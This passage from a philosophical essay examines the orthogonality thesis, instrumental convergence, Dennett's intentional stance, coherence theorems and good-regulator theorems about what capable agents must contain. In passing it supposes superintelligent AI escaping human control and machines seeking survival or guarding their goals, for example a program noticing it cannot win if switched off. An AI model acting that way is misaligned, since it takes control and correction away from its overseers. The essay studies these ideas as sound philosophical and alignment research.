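A few combinations of intelligence and goal fail even with Bostrom's definition. He points out that a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis but considers it false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time, and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

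Armstrong starts with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, to show that such agents are possible. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal it receives, so changing the signal makes the same agent pursue a different goal. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent with impossibly large resources whose task is to design an ordinary machine that pursues some goal G. If it succeeds, a machine with goal G can exist, even though the designer itself is impossible. But the designer can succeed only if an efficient machine with goal G is possible, which the argument was supposed to show.

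Armstrong's better argument is that anyone who denies that an efficient machine could have goal G must also believe that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build one. They must also believe that the society itself could not achieve G, however much it wanted to. This is hard to believe when G is counting sand, since a determined government could surely organise an excellent count of the grains on Boracay. But the officials would probably do it for their salaries, so counting would be only an instrumental goal for each of them. The example is therefore good evidence that the same abilities can serve almost any goal, but weaker evidence that a single mind could care about sand for its own sake.

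Armstrong observes that brilliant scientists have had very different politics and morals, from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with letter bombs. Great intelligence, at least at human levels, doesn't guarantee decency. But even the strangest of these people had several recognisably human concerns, so they are weaker evidence about a mind that cares only about paperclips.

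### Whether a superintelligence would have to be moral

Some people who reject the orthogonality thesis claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind would have good goals. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends a version of this claim based on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. It argues that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and that if it were rational, it would pursue pleasure. The paper puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis near 50 per cent.

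In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) points out that this conclusion requires two premises besides moral realism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three.

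Bostrom replies that even if fully rational agents must be moral, intelligent ones need not be. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Perhaps he is irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine could be excellent at finding means to its ends but lack whatever else it needs to understand morality.

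This reply works only because Bostrom's sense of "intelligence" is so narrow. His definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is presumably one of them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, conclude that the usual argument for AI risk relies on two different senses of the word. They set out the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
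2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" examines a two-step argument that AI is an existential risk. Step 1, which descends from Good's argument, is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. The paper finds this plausible for general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. Step 2 is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which the paper finds plausible for instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the steps, the conclusion does not follow.

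Müller and Cannon then try to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both steps are about general intelligence, step 2 becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, step 1 becomes doubtful. A chess program can beat everyone without being dangerous, because its calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take the wider world into account and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. But a program that can realise that could presumably also realise that some things matter more than winning.

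Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both steps. He agrees that a superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but denies that it would have to accept all of them. Greater intelligence makes us less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If a machine values only winning games of Go, it will judge a proposed new goal by how many games it would win. Caring about something else would usually make it win fewer games, so it would usually keep its old goal.

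There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that offers a paperclip maximiser a choice. If the maximiser changes its final goal to preserving ecosystems, the other machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. If the maximiser refuses, the other machine will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find. The maximiser would accept the offer, because giving up its goal would lead to more paperclips.

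Häggström is right that a mind can take more of the world into account without questioning its goals. A burglar may think about the locks, the neighbours, the weather and the police without asking whether burglary is wrong. People sometimes revise their goals, but this shows only that some intelligent minds do so, not that every intelligent mind would. Step 1 also does not seem to require moral wisdom, because a machine far better than people at getting its way in the real world would be hard to control whether or not it understood ethics.

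But his reply assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that its goal would then always have been to make paperclips until it found a worthier goal. We could redescribe any change of heart this way, so the answer makes it true by definition that final goals don't change in the light of moral reflection. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity", because the idea that stable final goals are possible is part of the theory he is defending. He also thinks it is debatable whether people have final goals. If people can be intelligent without them, perhaps machines can too.

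James Fodor complains more broadly that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* says too little about what intelligence is. He finds three meanings of the word in it: the ability to do nearly everything human minds do, a single quantity that can increase, and skill at prediction and planning. He thinks Bostrom needs the first meaning to argue that a machine would excel at everything from hacking to persuasion, the second to argue that its intelligence would grow explosively, and the third, narrower meaning to argue that it could have absurd goals.

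The criticism is fair, but a defender of Bostrom can answer part of it by replacing the word "intelligence" with more specific claims, such as the claim that a good enough planner would learn to persuade people whenever persuasion was useful. This might be false, but it doesn't depend on an ambiguous word, and we can look for evidence about it. Fodor also thinks it extraordinarily unlikely that a mind skilled at ethics, poetry and introspection would care only about paperclips. He may be right, but he is judging minds very unlike any we have met. Van Inwagen's doubts apply to Fodor's judgement as much as to Bostrom's remark that we can "easily conceive" of a machine that cares only about paperclips.

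### Which minds people are likely to build

Even if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, people may be very unlikely to build one. Bostrom explains in a note that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility, and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. But when he introduces the paperclip example, he writes that a machine with such a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This engineering claim is plausible if programmers write the goal directly into the code, since instructions to count sand are much shorter than a complete theory of human values. It is less obvious for a neural network that learns from human writing and feedback, because nobody writes its goals down in the same way. To predict what such a network will pursue, we need to know how it was trained and how well the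 results carry over to new situations.

Armstrong accepts this limit. He points out that a particular team will build the first advanced AI systems, using particular methods and aiming for particular goals. The team may succeed, or it may give a machine exactly the goals it intended and only later realise they were wrong. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

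Häggström argues that because we cannot be certain that the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, we should give some probability to its being false, and therefore to a catastrophe. This is correct, but it shows only that the probability is above zero, and it could still be one in a billion. He puts the actual risk over the next hundred years at roughly one in ten, based on a much longer argument in a book.

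Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. We might know what goal its designers chose and trust them to have succeeded, or we might know that they copied a human brain whose motives the machine could inherit. Both require facts about the people who build the machine and how they do it. The third relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as survival, are useful for almost any final goal. We could then expect many intelligent agents to seek these things without knowing their final goals. But a machine whose only goal is to finish today's translation has little reason to try to survive until tomorrow. If most of the machines people build are like this, knowing that survival is useful for most possible goals doesn't help much in predicting what they would want.

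A machine's goals might also change as it develops. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture this as a path through the space of possible goals, and ask where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they can end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, they all end at the one true morality. There might instead be a few endpoints, in which case designers would need to start the machine on a path that leads to a good one. We can't work out how many endpoints there are by analysing the concept of a goal.

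In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman called for a survey of what different minds can do and how their designs explain it. He expected the space of possible minds to contain many sharp breaks, rather than a smooth scale or a single line between things with minds and things without. Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties by which Sloman divided the space, such as whether a mind works serially or in parallel, whether it can model others, and whether it can delay its goals. Fourteen of them have two options each, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. But a combination that can be described may still be impossible, because one ability may depend on another. The list also gives no reason to think that any combination is more likely than the rest.

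Yampolskiy's own map of possible minds is much larger. He treats minds as programs, so each mind corresponds to a string of binary digits and therefore to a whole number. He argues that there are infinitely many by imagining a mind whose favourite number is N, then a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, and so on. He leaves the probabilities of different minds to a future field he calls "intellectology", but expects it to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds".

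It isn't clear what "most" means when there are infinitely many possible minds. Suppose we start with one kind mind and one cruel mind, and make endless copies of each with different favourite numbers. If we list them alternately, half of the minds on the list are kind. If we list ninety-nine cruel minds after each kind one, every mind still appears eventually, but only one in a hundred is kind. We could just as easily make ninety-nine in a hundred kind. Nor can we give every mind the same probability, because probabilities have to add up to one. The total over infinitely many minds would be infinite if that probability were above zero, and zero if it were zero.

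We could give simpler programs more weight, as the Legg-Hutter score does with simpler environments. But the resulting probabilities would come from our choice of rule, and engineers don't build machines by picking short programs at random. Even when we can count the possibilities properly, the count may be a poor guide to what people make. Almost all possible pages of letters are gibberish, but few of the pages in a library are, because writers don't choose their letters at random.

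## When a description in parts has to match the machinery

The designer of a chess program once complained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing inside the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

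We might use the designer's description to summarise the program's past games, predict its play in ordinary games, predict its play in new conditions, or change its habit with the queen without changing the rest of its play. Each use generally requires the description to match the machinery more closely than the one before.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, takes up Dennett's story and imagines several programs that would fit the remark:

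- One sets itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece whenever a certain situation arises. The situation usually arises early in the game, when that piece is the queen.
- One contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", and simply carries it out.
- One looks for moves with its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds nothing good enough. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare early in the game, so it reaches the queen too soon.
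- One follows tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit these tactics so that it can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen.

### Summaries and familiar conditions

Suppose the program brought its queen out early in 90 of its last 100 games. Then "It likes to get its queen out early" is a fair summary, whichever of these programs played the games. A summary has to be shorter than the record it summarises, but it doesn't have to match the machinery.

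In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in some data as real if we can describe the data with less information than it takes to list them item by item. Listing whether the queen came out early or late in each of 100 chess games takes 100 bits. If she came out early in all but ten, we can write "early, except in these ten games" and need only about 44 bits to identify the exceptions, because there are about 2⁴⁴ ways to choose ten games from a hundred. If she came out early in a random half of the games, usually no description would be shorter than the list.

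By this test, a pattern can be real even if nothing behind it has the same shape. Dennett made pictures of five black bars in two ways. First he had a program print bars with sharp edges and add random dots. Then he started with dots that clustered loosely around five positions, and repeatedly sharpened the contrast until edges appeared. The results look similar, even though the second process started without any bars. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if we could find the same pattern among structures in the brain. Dennett thinks beliefs may be more like the second set of bars, and may seem to have sharp edges because we describe them in words.

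We can predict the program's play in familiar conditions only if the causes of its behaviour also stay the same, but we don't need to know what those causes are. A player who faces the program every week can prepare to chase its queen without knowing why the program brings it out.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer's behavior. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to its circuits. From the design stance, we follow its program and assume every part works properly. From the intentional stance, we assume it has certain information and goals, and work out the most rational move. Someone repairing the computer needs the physical stance and someone redesigning it needs the design stance, but an opponent usually does best with the intentional stance. Dennett does not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires.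 We would make the same predictions if we called them an information store and a set of goal specifications.

The intentional stance can save an enormous amount of work. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to one rule about how many of their eight neighbours are on. Somebody could in principle arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. To predict its next move cell by cell, we would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Anyone who realised it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one.

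But two descriptions can disagree and both be useful. One opponent might think that the program likes to get its queen out early, while another thinks it likes open positions. Suppose both make money by betting on its moves, and neither can improve by studying the other's successes. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified its real beliefs. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises his position: whether a system is an agent depends on the observer, but how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour for a given observer is an objective fact. His position is reasonable if we only want predictions. If we want to change the program, it matters whether it contains an instruction about the queen, which a programmer can find out by reading the code.

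### New conditions

Cummins's programs might play alike against good opponents in ordinary chess, but we can work out conditions in which they would probably behave differently:

| Why the queen comes out early | Against an opponent who never attacks | If we add a piece stronger than the queen |
|---|---|---|
| The program aims to deploy its highest-rated piece | The queen still comes out | The new piece comes out instead |
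| The program carries out an instruction about the queen | The queen still comes out | The queen still comes out |
| The program finds too few aggressive moves with lesser pieces | The queen still comes out | The queen probably still comes out |
| Opponents threaten the knights | The queen stays at home | It depends which piece can best protect the knights |

To predict how the program will play in new conditions, we need to understand the causes of its play that those conditions affect. If only the opponents will change, we need to know whether they cause the habit, but not how the program rates its pieces. With a superintelligence, it is harder to tell which causes we need to understand, because nobody can list in advance all the conditions it will meet.

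*Behavior versus structure* gives the example of sorting algorithms, which all produce the same ordered list from a given input. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while quicksort repeatedly divides the list into smaller and larger items. For a million items, bubble sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while quicksort typically needs fewer than 30 million. Either will do if we only need the sorted list, but the choice matters if we need it by a deadline.

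Marr's three levels (task, algorithm and hardware) help to explain why a system's behaviour leaves so much about its machinery open. His example is a supermarket cash register. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, that they can pay for two piles separately without paying more, and that a refund cancels a purchase. Marr points out that these conditions define addition, but the register could represent the numbers in several ways and use various procedures, such as adding from the right and carrying. The same procedure can also run on very different hardware. For example, two engineers used a children's construction set to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses with a standard algorithm.

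Marr considers the levels only loosely coupled, so a choice at one level rarely settles the others. We can therefore work out what a system must compute before we know how it computes it. But the parts of our theory may not be parts of the machine. For example, a cash register has no component that keeps the total the same whatever order the goods are rung up in, because this is a property of addition.

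Behaviour can still tell us something about the procedure a system uses because, as Marr observes, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at their limits or when they lack crucial information. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Evidence from human perception convinced them that the first was wrong and the second roughly right, although both were based on the same theory of the task.

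Sometimes we can predict a system's behaviour in new conditions without knowing its machinery, because it is so good at its task. If a program is excellent at chess, we can expect it to find a simple checkmate in a position nobody has seen before. The intentional stance assumes the system is well designed, so it is bad at predicting flaws like bringing the queen out too early. To predict a particular move, we must also be able to find the best move ourselves. A weak player could predict that a superintelligence would win at chess, but not which moves it would play.

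### Changing one part

A description must match the machinery most closely when we want to change one part and leave the rest alone. If a specific instruction makes a chess program bring its queen out early, a programmer can delete that instruction. If the queen comes out in response to threats to the knights, there is no such instruction to delete. The programmer could forbid queen moves before move ten, but the program might then lose its knights. Changing its tactics for controlling the centre would be a better solution, but would affect much of its play.

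In 1962, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Such systems are easier to change piece by piece. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through, with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. If heat passes through a partition a hundred times as fast as through a wall between rooms, a temperature difference that halves in twenty minutes between cubicles might take a day and a half to halve between rooms.

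Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates such as their average temperature. An engineer testing a heater in one room can ignore the rest of the building for an afternoon, but not for a month. Similarly, a change to one part of a mind might seem to affect only that part in a short test, but still affect everything later.

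We also have to draw the divisions where the walls are. If we divide the building by tenant instead, and one firm rents half of every room, we can't heat that firm's space by itself.

Simon wrote that very few of the systems we can think of are nearly decomposable, but he thought nearly decomposable systems are common in nature because trial and error finds them more easily. A safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings, takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average to open by blind guessing. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, we can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. This is some reason to expect that a superintelligence built through many small improvements would have separable parts, but they needn't be the parts on our list. Simon also allowed that we may notice so many nearly decomposable systems partly because we find the others too hard to understand.

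*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that in non-linear systems small differences can have large effects, which makes it hard to separate one part's influence from another's. Suppose a fire alarm opens every door in Simon's building when any cubicle reaches 60 degrees. A one-degree difference in one cubicle can now change the temperature everywhere, even though the walls are as thick as before.

### What the expected-utility theorem proves

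People often divide an intelligent system into beliefs and goals. If these are separate parts, we should be able to change the goal, and the system should pursue the new one using the same beliefs.

Cummins describes two ways to diagnose a broken appliance. A novice believes that an appliance won't start unless it is plugged in, and infers that the plug is worth checking. An expert program might just follow the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug". Both check the plug, but if the goal changes to stopping a child from starting the appliance, only the novice's belief is useful. The novice can work out from it that unplugging the appliance would help, while the program's rule doesn't apply.

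A theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern can seem to show that every consistent agent has goals of this separate kind. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists its four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
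- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

The agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that

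the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)],

where E[u(X)] is the average utility of X's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose a win at chess has a utility of 1 and a loss has a utility of 0. If a program is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing, a draw has a utility of 0.6. The program will then prefer a draw to a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of winning, but will prefer a gamble with a 70 per cent chance to a draw.

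We worked out the 0.6 from the program's preferences without looking inside it. One program might multiply utilities by probabilities while another looks up the right choice in a table, but the theorem gives both the same utility function. It also doesn't single out one set of numbers, since utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for a win, a draw and a loss would represent the same preferences as 1, 0.6 and 0. The theorem therefore supports an as-if description, in which the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, whether or not it contains a utility function. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, so its beliefs can be part of the as-if description too.

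The description can become empty if we choose the outcomes freely. Suppose an outcome is a complete history of the world. We can give a utility of 1 to every history in which a system does what it actually does, and 0 to all others. Any system then maximises utility, even a stone. To learn anything from the description, we have to restrict the outcomes beforehand to things like wins, draws and losses.

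### Whether inconsistent agents lose out

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues that we should expect an advanced AI system to satisfy the axioms because inconsistent agents defeat themselves. For example, a traveller who would always pay for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, from San Francisco to San Jose, and from San Jose back to Berkeley will pay to go in circles. Any of the six consistent rankings of the three cities would prevent this, so the argument doesn't establish which city to prefer. Yudkowsky presents it as one of a large family of "coherence theorems".

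Thornley sets out the argument people base on these theorems. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

1. There are theorems which show that, unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
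3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Thornley argues that the first premise is false. Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Dutch book arguments show that agents with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments place no constraints on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

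Completeness is the most doubtful axiom. Suppose I have no preference between a Fabergé egg and my long-lost wedding album. If I were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make me prefer the egg. If I still have no preference after the dollar is added, I have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

A trader might try to exploit the gap. I have the egg, and the trader offers me the album for it. I have no preference, so I may accept. The trader then offers me a slightly damaged egg for the album, and I may accept that too. I now have a damaged egg when I could have kept a perfect one. But I don't have to make both trades. I can follow a policy of never choosing anything I like less than an option I have already turned down. I turned down the perfect egg when I took the album, so I refuse the damaged one.

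Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. It would do so only if it likes at least one of them no less than A. If the policy forbids B, the agent must like B less than A. The policy would then force it to act against its preferences only if it liked C less than B. But then, by transitivity, it would also like C less than A, and it would have had no reason to move on.

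One reply to Thornley offers a small coherence theorem. Suppose we can state how much an agent would pay for any move between possible worlds. If no series of moves can return it to its starting world with less money, its preferences cannot be circular. The proof generalises the taxi example. Thornley accepts the theorem, but points out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. Thornley's critic largely agrees about the mathematics, but thinks it unfair to call the original claim an error just because people left out some assumptions when stating it in English.

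Another reader suggested that an agent with Thornley's policy would increasingly appear to have complete preferences, because its past choices gradually fill the gaps. This may well be right, but two agents with identical preferences could fill their gaps differently if they received the same offers in a different order. Their apparent utility functions would then partly reflect what had happened to them, and wouldn't correspond to a goal either had from the beginning.

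Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments give us reason to expect a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This is more plausible than a strict proof, since an agent that notices it is wasting money has a reason to stop. The strength of the pressure depends on how often the agent meets situations that exploit its inconsistencies, and on how hard those inconsistencies are to remove. Assigning consistent values to everything can take a great deal of work, and the agent may lose less by making a few bad trades.

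Even if the pressure were irresistible, it would only make agents behave as if they maximised expected utility. A system could satisfy every axiom and still have no separate goal that we could find and replace.

### Whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like architecture

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether behaving like an agent implies having an agent-like architecture. By that he meant, roughly, a system that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. If the answer is yes, we could infer from a machine's success that it has these parts.

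The obvious counterexample is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. It could behave exactly like an agent without modelling or searching anything. But for 300 yes-or-no observations, it would need more than 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Garrabrant denies that the table directly refutes his conjecture, because perhaps it can only be produced by using an agent-like architecture to search for it. Chess has small tables of this kind, which give perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces. Computers filled them in by working backwards from checkmates. Garrabrant also considers a simple program that prints every possible table, but we might need an agent-like architecture to pick out one that works. His longer conjecture is therefore that the architecture must exist somewhere in the program, in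 its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

This version is easier to defend but less useful. Suppose a machine plays chess endings perfectly, and we want it to play a variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. If the machine searches for moves and has a separate goal, we might only have to replace the goal. If it instead looks up the best moves for ordinary chess in a table, it has no separate goal to replace, even though a search originally produced the table.

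Garrabrant also warns that we could make the conjecture trivially true by defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce. Very loose definitions of the parts have a similar effect. Some Sphex wasps repeat the same routine whenever they meet the same stimulus, which doesn't look much like planning. But if a "world model" is anything that carries information about the world, and "search" is any process that yields information about outcomes, we can count the wasp's evolutionary history as a search with a world model. Nearly every successful system would then qualify as having both parts, and we would learn very little about what is inside any of them.

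Another researcher, John Wentworth, has proposed a more demanding version. He asks whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The two must be separate subsystems that interact with the rest of the system only through limited channels. For instance, the search process should receive a problem and return a plan, with almost no other information passing in or out. This separation resembles Simon's rooms, and we would need it to inspect or replace one of the parts. Wentworth doesn't accept proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, which rules out the usual coherence theorems.

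One reader replied with a way to mix the parts together. Suppose a system first models the world and then plans, doing both by gradual improvement. Another system could start with some plan and repeatedly sample possible models of the world to improve it, without ever storing its overall view of the world. In the long run, it should arrive at the same plan, though it would generally need more computation. If this works, good performance alone doesn't guarantee that a system has separate parts. The reader thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient systems must keep modeling and planning separate.

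Alex Altair, who led a small team on the problem in 2024, tries to measure how much structure we could infer. He looks for a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values, and gives every policy π a score from 0, for no agent structure, to 1, for an ideal agent. Suppose a policy has run for a time t in many different environments, its performance falls short of the ideal by at most δ, and its description has a length of at most n. The hope is to prove that

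struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

where ε approaches zero as the test gets longer and the shortfall gets smaller.

The limit on length excludes giant tables, but it must leave room for an actual agent. The environments must also be varied enough to test whether a program can plan. If they were all mazes without loops, a program could solve every one by following the left-hand wall instead of planning.

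Altair does not yet call this a conjecture because its most important terms, including "struct", still need definitions. The claim could also be false, since some policies might perform perfectly in the long run without any agent structure. Mathematicians have made more progress on narrower questions, such as whether a capable agent must contain information from which we could recover a world model.

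## Theorems about what a capable agent must contain

Necessity theorems derive what a system must have from how well it performs. With the right ones, we could name some of the contents of a superintelligence before anyone builds one, without first settling whether everything that behaves like an agent is built like one. The best-known early attempt at such a theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

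### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady when something else disturbs them, such as a thermostat or the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood warm. They wanted to give brain science a theoretical basis. If good regulation requires a model, then a brain that is good at keeping its owner alive must build models of its surroundings.

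Their set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. For example, S might be the weather outside a house, R the setting of the heater and Z the temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcome gets harder to predict. They prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always gives the same response to the same state. In other words, there is a function h such that R = h(S).

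To prove this, suppose the best regulator sometimes responds to frost with the high setting and sometimes with the medium one, and the two settings lead to different temperatures. It could use one setting more and the other less, making the temperature that is already more common overall even more common. This would lower the entropy, so it wasn't the best regulator. If both settings lead to the same temperature, choosing between them at random has no effect on the temperature, and a simpler regulator would always use one of them.

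Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping". But the mapping can be trivial. Suppose the house is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference indoors. The simplest optimal regulator leaves the heater on one setting, so h gives the same response to every state. This regulator counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The outcome doesn't have to be good either, since the temperature of a house that is always at 50 degrees has zero entropy.

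The theorem also does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby admit that some regulators are just as successful without being models, but call them "unnecessarily complex". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks their paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

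Wentworth shows that a regulator can be forced to build a model if it has to pass what it knows through an information bottleneck. For example, a night nurse might have room for only a short note about a patient. The nurse can just write "operate" if the doctor will only decide whether to operate, but has to describe the patient's condition if the doctor might face any of a hundred decisions and the nurse doesn't know which. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) removes a different restriction by covering regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment.

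Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that applies to every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. They call a regulator good if, from a suitable start, it and its surroundings stay within some set of acceptable states forever. A thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees by switching the heater on at 21 and off at 23. The room is always between 19 and 23 degrees while the heater is on, and between 21 and 25 while it is off. So when the heater is on, we can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is in the lower range, and when the heater is off, that it is in the upper range. These "beliefs" are always true, and they change as they should when the heater switches.

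Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator, even a doorstop, as having beliefs. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer attributes to it one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere acceptable. A detective's beliefs change with each new clue, so the observer can use the same theorem to attribute a much more interesting model to the detective. In both cases the observer chooses what the system is for and how to interpret its states, although only some interpretations fit how it behaves. The theorem shows that we can describe a regulator as if it had beliefs, but since this applies even to a doorstop, we can't learn much from it about what is inside a regulator. For that, we need a more demanding standard of performance.

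### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for capability and proves that if an agent meets it, we can work out how the agent's environment behaves just by giving the agent goals and watching which actions it chooses.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P, which never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. A world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities P.

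The agent's goals are built from sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can be a single sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. If the repair takes six steps and reporting the fault takes one, the goal has a depth of 6.

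The failure rate δ is the most the agent can fall short of the best possible chance of success, as a fraction of that chance. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that this guarantee holds for every goal up to depth n, and that the agent never chooses at random.

Suppose we want to know how likely a sticky door is to open when the robot pushes it. We give the robot an either-or goal:

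- raise the left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times; or
- raise the right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't influence the door, so the best it can do is choose the more likely option and raise the arm that signals it. We repeat the question with different values of k. If the door opens with probability 0.7, the chance that it opens at most six times in ten tries is 35 per cent, and the chance that it opens at most seven times is 62 per cent. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. Because it switches at seven out of ten, we estimate the probability as 0.7.

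An imperfect robot can choose the worse option when the two are close. With δ = 0.5, it can do so whenever the worse option has at least half the chance of the better one. It might then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. With δ = 0.1, it still has to switch at 7, because choosing wrongly at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance by far more than a tenth.

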